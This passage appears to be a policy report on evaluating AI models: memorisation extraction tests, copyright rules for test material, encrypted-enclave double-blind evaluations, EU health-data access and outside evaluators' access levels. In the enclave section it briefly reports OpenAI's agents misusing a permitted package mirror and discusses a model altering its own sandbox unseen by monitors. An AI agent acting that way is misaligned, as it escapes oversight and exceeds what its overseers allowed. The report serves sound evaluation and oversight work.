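Sample size also limits what random tests can show. If evaluators test 10,000 random passages from the training data and extract none, then by the 3/n rule up to about 0.03% of all passages might still be extractable with the same method. In training data with a billion passages, that could be 300,000. Evaluators should therefore also run targeted tests on the material most likely to cause trouble, such as famous books, documents that appear many times, and sensitive records.

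If the evaluators find nothing after using several strong methods, realistic numbers of attempts and long openings, memorised data is much less likely to be easy to extract. The provider should report what the evaluators tried and found, but should not claim that the model has memorised nothing.

### What isolation adds

Isolating the model improves the accuracy of an extraction test. A model that can reach the web or the evaluators' reference documents might copy a passage from them, which would look like memorisation.

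The main benefit of an isolated environment is that evaluators can restrict who reads the text a test recovers, check what leaves the environment, and delete the text on time. They need these controls because a successful extraction creates a new copy of a protected passage, and a model may produce personal data about someone outside the evaluators' sample. Thousands of attempts can fill the logs with such material.

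Testers who have access to a model's token probabilities can avoid generating much of the memorised text. They can calculate p, the probability that the model would produce a given passage, and store only that score and a reference number for the passage. An outside evaluator who works through a commercial interface usually has to generate the text, and each request sends the opening of the document to the provider.

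The published report should also contain as little recovered text as possible. Ahmed and colleagues published full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain. They also notified the four providers and waited 90 days before publishing. These precautions limit the harm from the test, but the memorised text remains in the model, and anyone with access to the model may be able to extract it.

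## What copyrighted material may a test use?

Evaluators can often lawfully test a model on short passages from books that are still in copyright, but no court in the EU or the US appears to have ruled on copying works to evaluate a model. In the EU, the best argument is that the test is text and data mining, but a company cannot use that argument for a book whose publisher has opted out. In the US, the best argument is fair use. Both arguments are much weaker if the evaluators took the books from a pirate site.

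Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model copies novels. They choose 40 in-copyright novels and take five passages of about 75 words from each. A program gives the model the first half of each passage and compares the reply with the second half. The five passages from an 80,000-word novel make up less than 0.5% of its text.

Copyright can still apply to such small amounts. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice of the EU held that storing an 11-word extract can be a reproduction if the words express the author's own intellectual creation. A 75-word extract from a novel almost certainly meets that condition. The GDPR allows personal data to be processed when this is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but EU copyright law has no general equivalent, so the AI Act's duty to evaluate models doesn't remove the problem.

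### Six acts in one evaluation

Copyright gives the owner control over several separate acts, so the evaluators need to check each step of the test.

| Act | What happens in the worked case | EU mining exceptions | US fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting works | Evaluators scan or download the novels | Cover it if access is lawful | Depends heavily on the source |
| Storing the test set | 200 passages stay on a server | Cover it for a limited time | Good argument |
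| Feeding passages to the model | The harness sends the first halves | Probably cover it | Good argument |
| Producing outputs | The model writes some of the second halves | Disputed | Good argument if the outputs stay private |
| Keeping transcripts | Logs hold the passages and the replies | Cover it for a limited time | Good argument if there is a reason to keep them |
| Publishing the benchmark | The passages go online | Do not cover it | Weakest argument |

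Evaluators can avoid some copying. If they pick page numbers at random and scan only those pages, they never copy a whole book. However, they need the full text to search for the most heavily memorised parts of a book. They can also score passages from token probabilities, which avoids generating further copies.

### Is evaluating a model text and data mining?

Article 2(2) of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. In the worked case, a program generates such information by comparing the model's replies with the novels. It might report, for example, that the model copied 14 of the 200 passages.

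A German case supports this reading. LAION, a non-profit that compiles lists of captioned images for AI training, downloaded a photograph so that software could check whether it matched its caption. The photographer sued, and the Hamburg Regional Court held in September 2024 that this comparison was mining. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the EU Court, also interprets mining broadly. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), a press release on his November opinion, he thinks the mining exception generally allows the use of protected works to train language models. If copying a whole novel to build a model is mining, copying 375 words of it to calculate a percentage probably is too.

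The main argument against treating the test as text and data mining is that it analyses the model rather than the novels. Evaluators use the novels only to check the model's answers and learn nothing new about the novels themselves. The test also needs the author's exact wording, which copyright protects, while mining typically extracts facts or statistics. EU courts generally interpret copyright exceptions narrowly.

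The argument that testing counts as mining is stronger, because the definition doesn't limit what the information must be about. But it does require an *automated* technique. If evaluators give the model a chapter to summarise and employees grade the summary by reading both texts, people are doing most of the analysis, and a court could easily decide that the test is not mining.

### The two mining exceptions

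Under Article 3 of the Directive, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, may mine works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the owner has opted out. Hacker (2026) points out in *AI in EU Law* that commercial AI developers generally have to rely on Article 4.

A research organisation is a university, research institute or similar body whose main aim is scientific research, or teaching that includes such research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. A provider's own safety team would therefore not qualify, but a university laboratory that tests the provider's model might,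 even if the provider pays some of the costs.

Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. Buying the novel, using a library's subscription or reading a page freely available online normally meets this condition. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar rules out both obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and access gained by breaking through technical protection.

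Opt-outs are a bigger problem for providers. In 2024 Penguin Random House began adding a notice to its books that reserves them from the mining exception. Article 4 mentions machine-readable opt-outs only for works publicly available online, so a printed notice is probably enough for a printed book. For online works, Cornelißen reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may collect from a website, and would even accept terms of use if current crawlers can interpret them reliably.

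If 25 of the 40 novels carry a valid opt-out, a provider relying on Article 4 can use only 75 of its 200 passages. The smaller sample is biased because it leaves out books from the publishers who object most strongly to AI companies using their work. The model may have memorised those books anyway. To test for this, the provider needs licences, or a research organisation must run its own study under Article 3.

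The two exceptions also differ in how long evaluators can keep the copies. Article 3 allows research organisations to keep them for scientific research, including to verify results, if they store them with appropriate security. Article 4 allows evaluators to keep them only as long as the mining requires. A provider that runs the same 200 passages on every new model has a reasonable argument for keeping them between releases, but it shouldn't keep a folder of scanned novels in case someone needs it later.

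Neither exception covers publishing the passages. The evaluators can instead publish the edition and page of each passage, and a digital fingerprint so that others can check they have the same text. They may also be able to print a few short passages in a paper under the separate quotation exception, if they name the source and quote no more than they need.

### Temporary copies and database rights

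EU law has an older exception for temporary copies that form an essential part of a technical process. The copies must be transient or incidental, serve a lawful use or a transmission between third parties, and have no independent economic value. The first half of a passage may qualify while it is in the model's working memory, because the computer soon overwrites it, but the stored test set and the transcripts do not qualify. In *Infopaq*, the Court also required deletion to be automatic, so logs that an employee has to delete by hand do not meet the test.

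The EU gives the maker of a database a right separate from copyright if collecting, checking or presenting its contents took a substantial investment. The right normally lasts 15 years and covers extracting or reusing a substantial part of the database. Taking 200 passages from an online library of half a million books would rarely infringe this right, but copying another organisation's entire benchmark could. The mining exceptions also cover extraction from these databases, on the same conditions.

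Article 4 covers computer programs, but Article 3 does not. A university that copies commercial software to build a simulated company for an agent test must therefore respect opt-outs, even though it could ignore them when copying novels.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*: is memorised text a copy?

The worked case involves looking for text inside a model, so it matters whether that text is a copy. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided that such text was a copy. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs.

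Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. According to Conventus Law, the models reproduced them in reply to very simple prompts, such as a question about a song's refrain. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It held that the models' parameters contained fixed copies, even though GEMA could not point to the specific data that held each song.

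The court also held that Germany's mining exception covered neither the memorised lyrics nor the outputs, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. It largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. But the court rejected a claim that attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated personality rights, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025).

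This reasoning could create legal problems for evaluators as well as providers. If a model contains copies of novels, an evaluator who downloads it into a sandbox may be copying those novels again. The provider is also less clearly responsible for the outputs in an extraction test than in GEMA's case. There, the court held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, whose prompts were simple. Evaluators who supply half a passage and make thousands of attempts contribute much more to the outputs.

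The best defence is that the outputs are copies made for text and data mining, because they exist only for a program to compare with the novels. The Munich court did not consider this argument because GEMA's lyrics had not been produced in a sealed evaluation.

The judgment also covers only nine lyrics and, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, is a first-instance decision. The judges considered the mining exception so clearly inapplicable that they did not refer the question to the EU Court. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. There appears to be no appeal judgment yet.

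The English High Court reached a different result a week earlier in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" under UK law because the model did not store the images used to train it. The two courts considered different evidence and different legal questions, so their rulings do not flatly contradict each other. A judge who followed the English approach might still treat a model that can reproduce most of a novel differently from one that cannot reproduce any particular photograph.

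### *Like Company v Google*: what the EU Court may decide

*Like Company v Google* is the EU Court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, says Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions to the EU Court, two about training and two about the answers.

In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the two training questions, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. His view that the mining exception generally covers training is therefore an extra comment, and he warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

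For chatbot answers, he proposes that a publisher's reproduction right depends on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Facts alone remain free to use. A provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

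If the Court agrees, this last point would give providers a strong reason to run tests like the worked case, since a provider that has never tested for copying would struggle to show that its measures work. It would also make an agent test riskier if the agent can reach the live web and get past paywalls. But Szpunar's proposals concern answers a chatbot gives to the public, and answers in a sealed test do not replace newspaper purchases.

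The opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun their deliberations but have not announced a date for the judgment. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. This criticism matters more for whether publishers can negotiate with Google than for whether an evaluation counts as mining.

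### The four fair-use factors in the US

US law has no specific exception for text and data mining. Courts instead weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, which can include copying for commercial purposes. The 2025 and 2026 rulings on AI concern training, so they apply to the worked case only by analogy.

**Purpose and character of the use.** The test uses the words of a novel to measure copying instead of offering them to people to read, and this difference in purpose favours the evaluators. The closest precedent is probably *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which a federal appeals court held that the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin made fair use of students' essays by storing them and comparing new essays with them, even though the company was commercial and copied whole essays. Evaluators do something very similar when they check whether a model has copied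 novels.

Two rulings on AI training also support the case for using copyrighted material in tests. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup called training on books "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way in September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Ross had used thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to prepare training material for a legal search tool. Ross wanted the tool to compete directly with Westlaw, and the court held that its use of the headnotes served a highly similar purpose. Evaluators, by contrast, are not trying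 to sell a substitute for the 40 novels.

**Nature of the work.** Novels are highly creative, so this factor counts against the evaluators. Ross lost even though the headnotes in that case were much less creative.

**Amount used.** The test uses less than 0.5% of each novel, which favours the evaluators. If they scanned whole novels first, they should be able to explain why they needed to. It also matters whether the public can see the copied text. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* recounts that the first-instance court split the fair use factors between the two sides. Ross won on the amount used because its tool did not show the headnotes to users.

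The effect on the market is the strongest part of the evaluators' case, since nobody will buy 375 words on a locked server in place of a novel. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria thought that AI training could often harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, but the authors who sued Meta had not presented enough evidence of this. That argument fits evaluations poorly because they do not teach the model to write, unless the provider later trains on the transcripts.

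A publisher could still argue that it has lost a fee for licensing its books as test material. Bibas (2025) gave this argument some support in the first-instance decision in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* by counting harm to a *potential* market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training licences. The argument would be much stronger for a company that already sells exam questions to AI developers, because an evaluator who copied its questions would be using them for the same purpose as a paying customer.

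Overall, the worked case has a good claim to fair use, and a better one than most training. The Ross ruling does little to change this. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expect its reasoning to come up in generative AI cases almost immediately. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, predicts that the ruling will hurt AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

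In April 2026, the same appeals court had been more generous to UpCodes, a company that puts building codes and the technical standards in them online for people to read for free. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* reports that the court held this use was probably fair, even though UpCodes had copied the standards word for word. Exact copying can therefore be fair use if the purpose is different enough and the owner cannot show lost sales.

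### Why the source of the copy matters

In *Bartz*, Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned them and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria gave piracy less weight and judged Meta's downloads in light of what it used the books for.

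An evaluator shouldn't rely on the more lenient judge. Under US law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work whose owner registered it in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 40 novels, the total could be between $30,000 and $6 million, whereas buying them as paperbacks at $15 each costs $600.

In the EU, neither text and data mining exception covers material from a pirated source, because both require lawful access. Books3, which researchers have used to study memorisation, came from a pirate site. A European evaluator who wants to repeat such a study should get the books from a lawful source, even though the text would be the same.

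### Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom

Copying generally falls under the copyright law of the country where it happens, so an evaluator with servers in several countries can partly choose which rules apply. This choice helps less if people in other countries download the copied passages or can read them online.

**Japan** has the most favourable rule for the worked case. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows any necessary use of a work if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Its examples include data analysis and certain tests for developing technology. The rule covers companies, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The evaluators want the model to recite the novels only so that a program can count the matches, and nobody reads them for pleasure. However, the rule does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Japan's Agency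 for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, which could include a commercial benchmark.

**Singapore** allows copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies. The definition covers extracting and analysing information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve a computer program. A test meant to reduce a model's copying fits the second part well, so the dispute over whether evaluation counts as mining matters less there. The evaluators need lawful access and generally cannot use a copy that they know is pirated. They may share their copies only to verify results or for joint research. A contract cannot override the exception.

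**The United Kingdom** is stricter. Its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research by someone with lawful access. A government institute such as AISI could probably use it for the worked case, because the purpose of the research matters more than the kind of organisation. A provider testing its own product before release almost certainly could not, and would need licences or another, narrower exception. The exception also prohibits passing the copies to anyone else without the owner's permission. A contract cannot prevent copying that the exception allows.

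### What a sealed server changes

A sealed server prevents the public from reading the passages, which helps most with the fourth fair-use factor in the US. It also helps a research organisation in the EU meet Article 3's condition on secure storage, and it makes unreasonable harm to the owner less likely under Japanese law. If the passages stay off the internet, developers are also less likely to train future models on them by accident, so the benchmark stays useful longer.

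Evaluators who use copyrighted material in an isolated environment have still made a copy. Isolation does not make a pirated novel lawful, cancel a publisher's opt-out, or make a company's product test non-commercial under UK law. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider's logs may also hold copies that the evaluators cannot delete.

The seal also has to allow for the random samples in the provider's Model Report. If the report covers the copying test, the AI Office would receive perhaps five passages and the model's replies. A publisher is unlikely to worry about this, but a licence for the novels should mention it.

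Copyright owners may even benefit from the test. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) found in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for a French government advisory council, that it is almost impossible for copyright owners to prove that AI companies have used their works. An evaluation that finds copying gives them some of the evidence they lack. That prospect could persuade a publisher to allow the test, but it does not make the evaluators' own copies lawful.

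### Benchmark licences, terms of service and access locks

A benchmark's licence covers only what its creators had the right to license. If someone puts the 200 passages online under an open licence, it may cover the selection of passages, the questions and the scoring code, but not the novelists' words. An evaluator who downloads the benchmark should therefore check where its contents came from as well as its licence.

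The licence may also restrict who can use the benchmark and how. For example, a Creative Commons licence marked "NonCommercial" prohibits uses primarily intended for commercial advantage, which probably include a provider's test of a product before release. Other licences require users to credit the creators or forbid them from sharing altered versions. Benchmark creators often ask developers not to train on the test questions.

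If the evaluators need a licence for the novels, it should specify every act they plan, because permission to "use the text for AI testing" is too vague. The licence should allow them to scan the books, store the 200 passages until a certain date, run them through named models on named servers, keep the outputs for verification and publish the scores. Publishers are more likely to agree if the evaluators also promise not to train models on the text. Sending the passages to an outside evaluator needs separate permission unless an exception covers it.

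Terms of service can forbid copying that copyright law allows. In the EU, a contract cannot take away a research organisation's rights under Article 3, but it can restrict mining under Article 4. A provider that copies books automatically from an e-book service that bans this may therefore break its contract, even if the books carry no opt-out. In the US, courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. The terms of the service that hosts the tested model may also ban attempts to extract training data. Outside evaluators should get the provider's written permission before making thousands of such attempts.

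Many e-books are encrypted to prevent copying, and both EU and US law generally prohibit breaking such locks. An EU evaluator who can rely on a mining exception should ask the publisher for an unlocked copy rather than remove the lock. In the US, fair use is generally not a defence to breaking a lock. A US exemption covers researchers at non-profit universities who mine books that their institution lawfully owns or has licensed without a time limit, but it requires strong security and does not cover companies.

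In 2024, US officials rejected a proposed exemption from the law against breaking access locks for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI. They concluded that the obstacles researchers had described, such as suspended accounts, mostly came from companies' terms of service rather than from that law. For the worked case, the simplest solution is to scan pages from printed books, which have no locks.

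## How can outside evaluators test a model on data that cannot be shared?

The holder of sensitive data may not be allowed to release it, and a provider rarely hands over an unreleased model. Outside evaluators therefore usually have to persuade one side to trust the other. Encrypted hardware can keep the data secret from the provider and the model secret from the data holder. This approach worked in a 2026 trial with a small commercial model, but the trial used no personal data.

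Suppose a public institute wants to know how often an unreleased model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A hospital has 2,000 discharge letters, which tell family doctors how the hospital treated their patients, and its pharmacists have recorded the correct dose for each letter. These letters would make a good test because they contain odd abbreviations and contradictions that invented letters tend to lack. But the hospital is not allowed to share them, and the model's provider does not want its model on anyone else's computers.

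The provider mainly wants to protect the model's weights (its parameters), because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) mentions the cost of training, which was already tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, and the risk that thieves would misuse the weights.

Evaluators may also want to hide their questions from the provider, since a model that has trained on them will score too well. The hospital, by contrast, owes its patients confidentiality even if no model ever trains on their letters.

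### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the hospital reveals | What the provider reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital sends the letters to the provider | All the letters, and the correct doses if the provider does the scoring | Only the results | The hospital cannot see what happens to the copies |
| The provider installs the model at the hospital | Only the results | The weights and the code that runs them | Few providers will agree, and the hospital needs powerful computers |
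| The hospital sends queries through an interface (API) | Each letter it uses, in readable form | The model's answers | The provider's servers receive patients' data |
| Both sides use encrypted hardware | The results and most of the test code | The results and most of the code that runs the model | Both sides have to trust the chipmaker and usually a cloud company |

The usual arrangement is to query the model through an interface, which protects the weights and the list of correct doses well. Providers often promise not to store the queries, but the hospital has still disclosed the letters, so the GDPR's rules on processors and health data apply.

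If anyone can download a model, a hospital can run it on its own machines. This makes downloadable models much easier to test on private data than the most capable commercial ones, so published tests may provide little evidence about the models that matter most.

The two sides could also give everything to a trusted third party. The third party would see both the letters and the weights, so hospitals and AI companies would both have to trust it. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping test questions private, compares this option with encrypted hardware.

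### How encrypted hardware works

Computers can encrypt files on a disk and messages on a network, but they normally have to decrypt data in memory to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data while it is in use, by processing it in a sealed-off part of the hardware called a secure enclave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists the main elements of confidential computing as encrypted memory, proof of which software is running, and tight limits on what goes in and out.

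The proof comes from the chip. Its manufacturer builds in secret numbers that let the chip sign messages, and publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can build a test on this. In the hospital's case, it would work as follows:

1. The hospital and the provider agree on the test, and one of them rents the machine. The only special power this gives the renter is the ability to switch the machine off.
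2. The chip signs a report with a digital fingerprint of each layer of software it has loaded. Each side compares these fingerprints with those of software that it, or someone it trusts, has inspected. If any of them differ, it sends nothing.
3. Each side can upload a mock version of its secret, such as ten invented letters or a toy model, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. The hospital uploads the letters and the scoring code. The provider uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
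5. Each side reads and approves the other's code. It may black out trade secrets in its own code, but the software checks that the hidden lines use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen. When the machine stops, it destroys the key to its encrypted memory.

The hospital should also decide exactly what the results may contain. A single percentage can reveal little about a patient, but the model's full answers may repeat whole sentences from the letters. Those answers should go only to the hospital, whose pharmacists can check a sample.

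An enclave reduces the need for trust but does not remove it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the protection still depends on controlling who can enter the data centre. Trask and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they argue that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to work together to break it, and that the cloud company could not read the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

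### The trials so far

The first trial, in 2024, used only public material. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and AISI supplied a few biology questions. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of collaboration, ran the enclave. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and questions were in place.

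Two evaluations in 2026 used real confidential data. Google DeepMind announced them that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, an institute that audits AI, used unpublished prompts about dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts on harmful content.

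Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% for the extra computing time, from a 2023 article by the chipmaker NVIDIA. At that rate, a 20-hour test would take at most about 21 hours, but the trial did not measure the extra time. Staff time was the larger burden, because the organisations had to negotiate legal agreements and review code. The paper gives no safety scores, so it is evidence that the method can work but not of how safe the model is.

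Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than they imply. Google could not rewrite all its software using open components in time, so nobody outside the company could inspect or restrict all the code that handled the prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the model, rented out the machine and provided the service that verified the chip's report. A hospital should ask for a different cloud company, or at least an independent verifier.

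The trial also ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many connected machines, and the developers' next step is to extend the protection across all of them.

Agents are also hard to supervise in an enclave, because the people who would normally watch the run cannot see inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that the method could help with cyber tests, since a model that altered its own sandbox would change the fingerprint and stop the machine. But the chip takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so it may miss later changes. An agent can also misuse a service it has permission to use, as OpenAI's agents did with the package mirror, without altering any software that the chip has measured. The discharge letters are much better suited to an enclave, since the model only has to read a letter and name a dose.

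The closest precedent for the hospital is MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI. It sends the model to each hospital so that patients' data never leaves, and it has also tested encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud. But specialised imaging models are generally much smaller than general-purpose ones. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

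### Article 59 of the AI Act

A few provisions of EU law require an isolated environment. Article 59 of the AI Act lets participants in a regulatory sandbox develop and test certain AI systems on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. They must keep the data in a "functionally separate, isolated and protected data processing environment" under the future provider's control, and only authorised people may access it.

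Isolation is one of ten conditions in the Act's 2024 text. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas, including public health. The personal data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be enough. The test may not lead to decisions about the people in the data. Participants must watch for risks to those people, be able to stop the processing, and delete the data when they leave the sandbox or the retention period ends. Personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it.

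A provider could not use Article 59 for a general evaluation of its model. The article covers particular AI systems, and the duty to evaluate general-purpose models is not among the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that builds a prescribing assistant on that model has a much better claim, because treating disease is one of the article's listed purposes and the assistant may well be a high-risk system.

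Even that company may have to wait until August 2027 for a national regulatory sandbox. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that smaller companies will have priority in any EU-level sandbox.

Article 59 would also not overcome the hospital's reluctance. It allows the letters to be reused under certain conditions but does not require the hospital to provide them, and the isolated environment belongs to the company.

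### Secure processing environments

In a secure processing environment, an arrangement used in two EU laws, the data holder or a public authority keeps control of the data. Approved users work on the data inside it, and the operator supervises what they display, copy and take out.

Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, a public body that allows others to reuse its protected data may require them to work in a secure processing environment, either remotely or, if remote access would be too risky, on the premises. The body can check their results and forbid them to use any that would endanger other people's rights. The Act does not limit reuse to research, so a public hospital could allow a safety test of a general-purpose model in such an environment. But the Act does not oblige the hospital to do so, and it provides no legal basis for using personal data. If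 adopted, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would also move these rules into another law, the Data Act.

The European Health Data Space regulation is more useful for the discharge letters. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main rules on reusing health data apply only from 26 March 2029, or from 2031 for some categories, such as genetic data. The institute could then apply for a permit from a national health data access body, which would normally decide within three months. If the body grants the permit, the hospital must supply the letters, except those of patients who have opted out.

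The regulation allows reuse only for listed purposes. One is health-related scientific research, including the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", and the regulation gives AI systems as an example. The term "algorithms" is broad enough to cover a general-purpose model, even though the model is not itself an AI system. The institute's test has a good chance of qualifying because it also concerns the safety of medical treatment. A test of whether the model can hack a network would not qualify just because the network contained patient records.

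Users get anonymised data unless they can show that they need pseudonymised data. The institute could probably show this, because removing everything that might identify a patient from a long letter could also remove the kidney problem that makes a dose dangerous. The institute would have to work in a secure processing environment that keeps access logs for at least a year, and it could take out only non-personal results.

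These rules create two practical problems for evaluators. First, the model has to run inside the environment, because sending the letters to the provider's interface would take personal data out. The provider would have to install its weights on machines that someone else runs. An enclave inside the facility could protect the weights, and the Commission, which has until March 2027 to set technical requirements, could usefully say in them whether enclaves are acceptable. Second, transcripts that quote the letters cannot leave the environment. If the provider wants to rely on the test in its Model Report, the AI Office may have to examine the required samples inside the environment or accept samples with the patients' details removed.

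Until 2029, national law decides how evaluators can get health records. Finland already has a permit authority, Findata, and generally requires researchers to analyse individual patients' records in a secure environment.

### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, as well as running their own tests. A provider can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if an early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

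Evaluators are qualified if they have the right expertise and adequate information security, and agree to protect the provider's confidential information. Like the provider's own testers, they should get suitable access, enough time, and relevant information such as past test results.

After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to their models under Measure 3.5. This access includes the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning. Signatories can provide it through an interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by public download. They may not train on the evaluators' questions or the models' answers without permission, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

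The ban on training would reassure the hospital somewhat, but the provider would still receive the letters. The Code also covers only systemic risks. Dangerous doses are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so the institute would probably need the provider to cooperate voluntarily.

Developers that give evaluators access voluntarily can also withhold it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026, but did give access to comparable US organisations. The *Financial Times* said this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. AISI later received a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

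### How much access do evaluators need?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what companies and evaluators had published about outside tests. Evaluators could often send prompts and read the outputs but could not examine the model's internal workings. They also received little technical information and had days rather than weeks to run their tests. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

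The Code requires "appropriate" access without saying exactly what that means. The study proposes three levels to make it more concrete, each including everything in the level before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including written reasoning and versions with few safeguards | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions), safeguards, and broad topics in the training data | Minor updates and low-risk models |
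| AL2 | Token probabilities, and fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data | How the provider ran its own tests | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | The model's full internal activity | Detailed contents of the training data, and full internal test reports | Models whose release depends on the result |

The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, and the third gives them more. Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the Code and that companies could offer AL2 now. Their reading of the Code is reasonable but not official. They also call AL1 current "best practice", although evaluators in several of their own examples had far fewer than 20 business days. The levels are more convincing as a shared vocabulary than as a description of what companies do.

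Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For instance, evaluators who can fine-tune a model may bring out abilities that it does not show in response to ordinary prompts. But access to token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and access to a version with few safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

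For the hospital, deeper access to the model could mean using fewer patients' letters. If the model gives one answer per letter, the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the estimated error rate is

r(1 − r) / n

where r is the average chance of a wrong dose and n is the number of letters. If the evaluators can read the exact chance of a wrong dose for each letter, the variance falls to

s² / n

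where s is the standard deviation of that chance between letters. If r and s are both 10%, the first method needs nine times as many letters, so 100 letters would give the same precision as 900. This works best when the answer is short and the model gives it immediately. If the model reasons at length first, the evaluators can instead ask about each letter many times, which needs only AL1 but more computing time.

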